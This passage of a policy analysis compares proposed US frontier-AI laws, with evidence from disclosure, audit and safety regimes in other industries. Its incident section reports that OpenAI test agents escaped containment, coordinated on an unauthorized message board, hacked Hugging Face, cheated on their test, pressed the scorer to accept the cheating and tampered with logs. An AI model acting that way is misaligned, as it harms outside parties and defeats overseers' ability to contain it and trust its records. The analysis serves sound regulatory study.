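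Obernolte accepted outside audits and large daily fines as his side of a trade. Trahan's revisions would take back most of what he received in return and add corrective orders and assigned evaluators to the federal duties. He would still get a federal system that might persuade some states not to write their own laws. If the revised bill keeps the July version's emergency procedure, companies would also keep some protection from improvised orders like the one against Fable 5. That protection is valuable to Anthropic, but it is hard to persuade a Republican of its value if he doesn't think his own administration abused its power.

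Trahan could not make the changes alone. Obernolte is the lead sponsor of H.R. 9925, and its text can change only through amendments in committee or on the House floor. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January, and its supporters can then introduce a new version under a different lead sponsor. If Obernolte refused to join them, they would lose the Republican most closely identified with the bill.

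### Could a bill without preemption become law?

A Democratic House could probably pass a federal floor. Passing it in the Senate would be much harder, even with 56 Democratic seats. Josh Hawley is an obvious Republican to approach, since his testing bill leaves state laws alone, but supporters would need at least three more Republicans to reach 60 votes and could not lose any Democrats. The 99–1 vote against the state moratorium in 2025 is weak evidence of that support, because many senators who voted that way might still oppose new federal duties.

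President Trump would be a bigger obstacle. He has demanded a single federal standard, and in September he said the government already had enough power over AI companies. A bill that created new duties and left state laws in force would conflict with both positions. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, at least 11 of them Republican, and 290 in the House if every member voted.

Supporters could attach the bill to legislation that Trump wanted, such as the annual defense authorization. That would make a veto less attractive but would not prevent one. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him, and many Republicans voted to override because they wanted the defense provisions. Republican leaders might also refuse to let a disputed AI section into the bill.

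Trump therefore seems unlikely to sign a law without some preemption, unless a serious incident changes his mind. The preemption could differ from the July version. Congress could keep each state law in force until the matching federal duty was working, which would meet the objection about timing. It could also treat compliance with an equally strict federal rule as compliance with the state rule, as ARI suggests, so that companies would file fewer duplicate reports. Cantwell has left room for a deal if the federal standard is strong enough. Republicans would still have to accept that a state could act where Congress had not, and Democrats would have to agree on how strong a federal rule must be before it replaces a state one.

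As of early December 2026, H.R. 9925 had apparently not received a committee vote, and the SAFE AI Act was still an outline.

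## Evidence from other industries on disclosure, audits and binding rules

None of the federal AI bills has taken effect, and California's law has been in force for less than a year. Arguments about them therefore rely largely on predictions of how companies will respond when they must publish information, write a safety plan, hire an auditor or meet a standard. Governments have imposed all of these duties on other industries, and researchers and official investigators have studied some of the results.

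### Restaurant grades and public disclosure

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. In January 1998 the county began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade for its inspection, and most of the county's cities soon required restaurants to display it. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

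*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles County restaurants raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California. This drop suggests that kitchens became cleaner, and that scores rose not only because inspectors graded more generously once a low grade could drive away customers.

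Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grading since then, and supporters often cited the fall in illness. Nobody re-examined that finding for nearly 15 years. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and collected reports of illnesses that did not lead to a hospital stay. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck Southern California, including Los Angeles, before grading began. The main cause appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Illness was already falling steeply when the grade cards were introduced. Northern California had no such outbreak to recover from, so Los Angeles seemed to improve unusually fast by comparison.

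Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy in those years. The model estimated that grading had cut hospital admissions there by about a quarter, about the same as in Los Angeles. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 41 percent in 1998, twice the drop in Los Angeles.

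The model also contained a mistake. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, since restaurant hygiene should not affect them. The effect of grading should then be

(change in food-related illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere).

But the model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, where food-related admissions were in fact falling while other digestive admissions were rising. Without that assumption, and with Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of grading was close to zero. Food-related admissions fell by about 17 percent in both Los Angeles and the comparison area, and other digestive admissions rose by 8 or 9 percent in both.

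In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen relative to the rest of the state, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline had begun in 1994. They added that inspectors needed months to grade more than 20,000 restaurants, so any effect of grading should have appeared first in Los Angeles. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation.

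Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so customers may well have responded to the grades. Without the hospital result, however, it is hard to tell whether scores rose because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors were more lenient.

Other studies are more favorable to disclosure. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that after New York City introduced restaurant letter grades, salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. The study compares one city with its surroundings, so another change in the city could explain the difference. A 1996 law required American water suppliers to tell their customers each year about any violations of drinking-water rules. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020),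 a review of regulatory methods, cites research by Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead that found mailing these notices cut later violations by 30 to 44 percent. Most households cannot switch water suppliers, so this result suggests that public pressure can work without the threat of losing customers.

The water suppliers had to disclose violations of a binding safety standard, so ordinary customers could understand that a disclosure meant a problem. California's S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act's duties for smaller developers provide no such benchmark. The water study is therefore better evidence for adding disclosure to safety standards than for using disclosure alone.

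Restaurant grades also have advantages that AI disclosures lack. A government inspector awards them on a common scale, and the diners who read them are the people who might get sick. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, and many of the people at risk are not their customers. Even simple grades can be unreliable. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge*, based on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that New York's inspectors differed widely in their scoring. Leslie warned, in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), that health insurers given report cards might chase the best grade even if it measured the wrong things. AI developers could do the same by training models to do well on published safety tests.

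The restaurant dispute also suggests that the effect of an AI disclosure law will be hard to measure. Researchers with data on thousands of restaurants and a whole state's hospitals mistook the end of an outbreak for the effect of a policy. S.B. 53 covers perhaps eight companies, so if California records fewer AI incidents in 2028 than in 2027, it will be nearly impossible to show that the law caused the drop.

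### Safety plans that companies write themselves

The closest precedent for a safety framework comes from the regulation of chemical pollution. In the 1990s, 14 states required manufacturing plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to write their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws did not specify how plants had to reduce it or by how much. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those in the 14 states with those elsewhere. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution.

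*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* reports that, in Bennear's study, the planning laws reduced releases by about 30 percent, but the difference between plants in states with the laws and plants in other states had disappeared after six years. Managers may have found the cheap improvements early and then treated planning as paperwork. Plants in other states may also have caught up, in which case the laws brought forward reductions that would have happened anyway. The study supports the claim that a duty to plan can change what companies do, but not that the effect lasts.

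The states that passed these laws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected pollution. The figures also came from the plants' own reports, and a plant had to report a chemical only if it used more than a set amount. A plant that dropped just below the threshold could stop reporting the chemical while still releasing it. Related research on Massachusetts, described in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), found that such thresholds might account for up to 40 percent of the state's reported decline. The AI bills also have thresholds, and a developer could avoid the FRONTIER Act's duty to have a framework by keeping its spending just below $1 billion over three years.

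In a theoretical model from the same research project, planning rules are likely to cost less than other kinds of regulation when companies differ greatly from one another, when the risk is hard to measure and its size uncertain, and when a regulator would need a great deal of information to write detailed rules. Frontier AI meets all of these conditions except the first, since the few large developers build fairly similar products. But a regulator that cannot measure a risk will also struggle to tell a serious plan from an empty one. This is a good reason for the FRONTIER Act to set minimum requirements for frameworks and have them reviewed every year.

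The AI bills are stronger than planning rules need to be, because they would penalize a company for departing from its own plan. The effect might also last longer in AI, where each new model raises new dangers to plan for. But six years is a very long time in AI, and a company might lose enthusiasm sooner.

Toxic releases are also much easier to study than catastrophes, because factories pollute every day and report the amounts in pounds. Offshore oil drilling is a closer match for catastrophic risk. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 workers in 1988, Britain began requiring operators to write a safety plan for each installation and have a regulator approve it. Norway requires plans but not approval, and the United States added compulsory plans with outside audits after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Large accidents are too rare to show whether government approval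 makes a difference, and the review of regulatory methods concludes that it is too early to say which of the three approaches works best.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors comes from a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

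The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 factories to a new audit system for two years. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers revisited some of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

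Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is consistent with auditors inventing numbers to satisfy their clients. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The difference also appeared among auditing firms that worked under both systems, so it did not come only from using more honest firms.

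The factories then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the usual variation between factories, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Because factories were randomly assigned to the new system, an outside event like the salmonella outbreak is very unlikely to explain the result.

This experiment is strong evidence against letting developers choose their own verifiers, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does, and in favor of Trahan's November revision, under which the government would assign evaluators. It also counts against Anthropic's draft, which would let developers hire self-certified evaluators. However, the experiment combined assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. A law that copied only the assignment of auditors might achieve less.

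The fall in pollution probably also depended on the regulator's power to act on honest reports. Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to close or have its water and electricity cut off, and the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an accurate reading. Under the July bill, a very large developer could lawfully ignore the recommendations in an equally honest report from its IVO. Adding the power to issue corrective orders would make the AI audit system more like the one in the experiment.

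The comparison is weakest on measurement. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement the next week. But two honest evaluators could disagree about whether an AI model's safeguards are adequate, so a disagreement would not show that one of them was biased. Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan to have two verifiers examine each risk would still reveal large differences between their findings, but someone would have to decide which verifier was right. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random, while AI may have too few qualified evaluators for that.

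### Standards, and the people who check them

Binding standards can change an industry, but companies often do no more than the standards require. American fuel-economy rules, in force since 1975, raised the target for cars from 18 miles per gallon to 27.5 by 1985. Carmakers faced fines for each mile per gallon they fell short, and they followed the target closely. The government then set no new requirements until the early 2000s, and according to the review of regulatory methods, engineers used their advances in that period to make cars faster and more powerful instead of more economical. The rules also set a lower target for light trucks, so carmakers redesigned large cars to count as trucks, which helped create the boom in sport utility vehicles. An AI standard fixed by statute could have the same problems much sooner.

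Flexible standards are risky when technology is new, as New Zealand found with its building rules. It replaced detailed requirements with standards that specified results and let builders choose their materials. Builders tried cheaper materials, but neither they nor the inspectors had enough experience to know whether these would keep out water. Thousands of buildings leaked badly. If a rule required an AI filter to "prevent" weapons assistance and nobody had a reliable test for this, regulators would similarly struggle to know whether a filter complied.

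The Boeing 737 MAX shows why it matters who checks compliance with safety standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets standards for airliners and must certify a design before airlines can carry passengers in it, which is a form of pre-release approval. The agency cannot inspect everything, so the law allows it to delegate checks to private individuals and companies. About 1,500 Boeing employees could approve work on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

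Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made the software much more powerful in 2016, late in the certification process. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known about the change, but key certification engineers had not. The FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing.

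The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS.

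Unlike this arrangement, the FRONTIER Act would not allow an IVO to be part of the company it assessed. But an IVO that earned most of its income from one developer would face some of the same pressure, and an Under Secretary with too few staff would depend on what verifiers and developers chose to emphasize. The MAX case also supports ARI's proposal that government examiners keep doing some of the work themselves, since officials who only read other people's conclusions may miss something important. AI developers can change a model or its filters after an assessment far more easily than Boeing could alter an aircraft, so a report issued every six months could be out of date within days.

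Binding standards can be useful despite what happened with the MAX. Airline crashes became much rarer during decades in which the FAA delegated much of its work. After the second crash, the government also had the power to ground the MAX, and it kept the plane out of American service for 20 months while Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors.

The FAA was late to use that power. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would likewise depend on an official's willingness to act. The FAA could estimate the danger from decades of accident records and a known number of flights,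 whereas the Secretary of Commerce would have to judge a new model with no comparable record, and perhaps before it had harmed anyone.

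## One incident under each proposal

A real incident makes the proposals easier to compare. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. This is a hard case for most of the bills because it began inside a company, mainly involved a model that no customer could use, and injured nobody.

### The break-in and what OpenAI knew

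OpenAI was testing how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable research prototype could hack. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the prototype. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Copies of the models, working as agents on separate test problems, got onto the internet anyway. From July 11 to 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

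METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR staff members and one from the research group Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), writes that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

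OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around May 26 that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a software service in the research environment. The company took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on July 7, before its incident-response leaders understood how significant the agents' communication was.

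Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Another alarm at OpenAI on July 19 led the company to connect the two events on July 20. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

### California's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed warning signs, and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Bonta also accuses the company of answering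 subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's own dates support the claim about warning signs but are less useful for proving deception, because a company can sincerely believe in controls that later fail.

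### Whether the proposals cover an internal test

Most of the proposals apply only to models above a computation threshold. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computation it used to train either model, so it is only a reasonable guess that both exceed 10^26 operations.

It is less clear whether a law on "internal use" covers a company's own tests. Section 22757.12(d) of S.B. 53 requires regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a developer could argue that testing the prototype did not count as using it. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That suggests the company doubted that the existing text covered them. If Congress copied the text of S.B. 53, the federal law would be unclear on the same point.

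The FRONTIER Act has less of this problem. Its verifiers would assess models that a company uses only internally, and its emergency power in section 8 covers development and internal use. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also cover the prototype, because a developer's duties begin when it prepares to train a model. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) covers development and internal deployment, and its list of risks includes hacking and loss of control.

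The reported Senate terms might have missed the incident entirely, because they may have covered neither unreleased models nor hacking.

### What would have revealed it

California officials decided that S.B. 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, so the only category in the law that could apply was a model deceiving its developer.

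*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that this category might apply but probably does not. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the exception for tests meant to provoke deception would not clearly apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. But the law also requires the deception to show materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

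They wrote in July and Snow spoke in early August, before the investigators reported the attempted log tampering on August 26. The tampering is better evidence of deception than either had. The state could also cite OpenAI's technical report, which describes the agents' hacking abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape," as evidence of catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had to report the incident after all. Its report would have contained little, since the version of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. If the 15 days ran from July 20, the report would have been due by August 4, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

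Under the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control is reportable even if it hurts no one, so the main question is which warning should have started the 72-hour deadline.

| What OpenAI noticed | Date | Report due | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent using the message board, and unauthorized internet access | About May 26 | May 29 | 43 days before the break-in began |
| A monitoring alarm, traced to the hacking test | June 27 | June 30 | 11 days before |
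| Agents' takeover of a software service | July 5 | July 8 | 3 days before |
| The link to Hugging Face | July 20 | July 23 | 12 days after |

OpenAI could argue for July 23, because the bill does not define loss of control and the company believed its repairs of July 5 and 6 were enough. On that reading, the government would have learned of the incident from the news. Trahan's revisions would make this argument much harder by adding a duty to report near misses. A model taking over part of the system meant to contain it is a good example of a near miss, even if it affects no outsider. If the 72-hour deadline also applied to near misses, which is a guess, the Commerce Department should have received at least one report before July 11.

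The Hawley–Blumenthal bill imposes no comparable duty. Subsection (a) requires developers to hand over materials only on request, so the Energy Department would first have had to know what to ask for. After July 21, the department could have demanded records that METR never examined. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators had agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well the company responded. The department could have asked about both if its testing program needed the information, but its test results would have been classified.

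Under ARI's blueprint, a developer would have to state in its framework when it would notify the government, and the regulator could reject weak criteria. Government examiners assigned to OpenAI might also have seen the June alarm themselves. Press accounts of the Senate terms mention no duty to report incidents. The Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof of reasonable precautions, but had no public reason in June to suspect a problem.

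None of the six proposals clearly requires a developer to tell the public about an incident like this. Reports under the FRONTIER Act would be confidential, and Hugging Face would probably still have announced the break-in first.

### What would have punished it

Restarting the tests on July 7 did not in itself violate S.B. 53. The state would need to show that OpenAI had departed from its published safety framework or made a materially false statement about its safety practices. Bonta alleges that the company broke its own "internal policies," but S.B. 53 makes such a breach illegal only if the policy was part of the published framework.

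The caption of Bonta's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention S.B. 53. Under the competition law, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with up to $1 million per violation under section 22757.15 of S.B. 53. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by two defendants, the total would be $400,000, but it could be much larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The older laws also allow a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, whereas S.B. 53 provides only for fines.

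The FRONTIER Act would add a fine of up to $1 million a day for late reporting. If a report had been due on July 8 and OpenAI had filed it on July 21, the maximum fine would be $13 million. The attorney general could also seek a fine or an injunction under section 4 if OpenAI had violated its framework. California's suit would probably survive, because the act leaves general state laws in force. But OpenAI might object if a judge ordered it to hire an auditor or report future incidents, because the act displaces state rules on those subjects.

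The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would punish developers who refuse to cooperate with federal testing, so OpenAI could have lost control of its agents and owed nothing as long as it had cooperated fully. Under ARI's blueprint, liability would depend on whether the regulator had already set a standard for containing models during tests.

A duty of care suits these facts better than a promise the company wrote for itself. A judge would ask whether a careful developer would have restarted the tests two days after finding that its agents had taken over part of the research environment. OpenAI would have more trouble defending that decision because its technical report says safeguards already used in its products would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe. OpenAI could perhaps have used them to monitor the tests without blocking anything, which would have left the measurements intact. Under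 Learned Hand's negligence test, the burden of that precaution looks small.

OpenAI would still have had good defenses under the Senate terms. The duty concerned catastrophic risks, and access to five datasets falls far short of a catastrophe. To rule against OpenAI, a court would have had to accept that the same carelessness could foreseeably have led to something far worse.

### What would have prevented it

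OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in came between July 5, when it discovered the takeover, and July 7, when it restarted the tests. S.B. 53 would not have given the state power to intervene in those two days. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, S.B. 1047, would have covered the incident. The bill's yearly audits might have exposed weak monitoring, but its duty of care concerned critical harms, which are much larger than the harm in this incident.

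Federal testing under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill might have shown earlier that the prototype tended to cheat and escape. The Energy Department could then have recommended better containment, but OpenAI would have been free to ignore the advice. The bill's main sanction, a ban on release, would have had no effect on a prototype OpenAI did not plan to release. Federal testers would also have had to contain the same agents during testing, and the bill sets no rules for doing so.

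The FRONTIER Act offers more ways to intervene, but each is limited. The Under Secretary could use section 3 to require every framework to cover containment during tests, but the bill does not list containment itself. A verifier could have criticized OpenAI's monitoring, but the verifier's reports might be six months apart, and OpenAI could refuse its recommendations. The Secretary of Commerce could have stopped the tests under section 8 only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A brief report on July 8 that agents had taken over an internal software service would hardly have supported that finding.

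The Secretary would have had a stronger case for an emergency order after the break-in, but by July 25 OpenAI had voluntarily stopped all training and use of the prototype. An order would mainly have let the government set the conditions for restarting, which OpenAI instead set itself.

Trahan's revisions would let the government order a specific repair without declaring an emergency. If OpenAI had reported the June 27 alarm on June 30, officials would have had eleven days to investigate and require better isolation or monitoring. A first report on July 8 would have left them three days, and even a well-staffed office might need longer to work out what had failed.

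ARI's blueprint would have been the most likely to prevent the break-in. An examiner who learned of the July 5 takeover could have objected that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, which might have kept the tests from resuming. This assumes that an examiner's objection would trigger the blueprint's halt on development, and that the halt would cover tests. The examiner would also have had to recognize a danger that OpenAI's leaders missed.

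A standard that only required an isolated test environment might not have helped. OpenAI believed its environment was isolated, and the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. A better rule would have required the company to stop testing after any escape until someone outside the test team approved a restart. Few regulators would have thought to write that rule in early 2026, since OpenAI calls this the first known attack of its kind by a group of AI agents. This supports the argument for gathering information first. But OpenAI had the information by late May, and the disclosure laws then in force did not require the company to share it.

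### Where the labels mislead

In the state's view, S.B. 53 did not require disclosure of the year's best-known AI incident, even though the law has "transparency" in its title. Its most useful provision in this case is the penalty for breaking a published safety promise. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains no standard that OpenAI could have failed, although it sounds like a safety-standards law.

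The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan presented as a transparency and oversight bill, would let one official shut down an unreleased model in an emergency but would give officials little power to order repairs before an emergency. Her November revisions move toward standards, but the corrective orders would depend on a disclosure duty, because officials cannot order a company to fix a failure they don't know about. ARI's plan deserves the "standards" label, although in this incident its examiners and its power to halt work would probably have mattered more than any written standard.

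The table's entries for the Senate terms rely on press reports. The entries for Trahan's revisions assume she would keep the parts of the July bill she did not propose to change.

| Proposal | Who writes the safety rule | Who checks | Can the government order a fix? | Can it stop a model? | Effect on state law | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 as a federal model | The developer | No required auditor; the attorney general can sue | No | No | Congress would have to decide | One Democrat, in California |
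| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nobody yet; the Energy Department would recommend standards to Congress | The Energy Department | No | Only the release of a model whose developer has not cooperated with testing | None | One Republican, one Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer, subject to federal minimums; Congress sets the benchmark for verifiers | Private auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Only through a court, if a developer breaks its framework | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Displaces state rules on three subjects | Three Republicans, three Democrats |
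| ARI blueprint | A federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Yes | Yes, for 72 hours, then with a court's approval | Stricter state laws survive | None; an advocacy group's proposal |
| Reported Senate terms | Congress, as a general duty of care; the Commerce Secretary would interpret it first | Government auditors | Not reported | Yes, before release; the courts' role was unsettled | Displaces state laws on certain risks | Two Republicans and one Democrat negotiated; no bill introduced |
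| Trahan's revisions | The developer, subject to federal minimums and corrective orders | Evaluators assigned by the government | Yes | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Stricter state laws survive | One Democrat; no Republican sponsor appears to have endorsed them |
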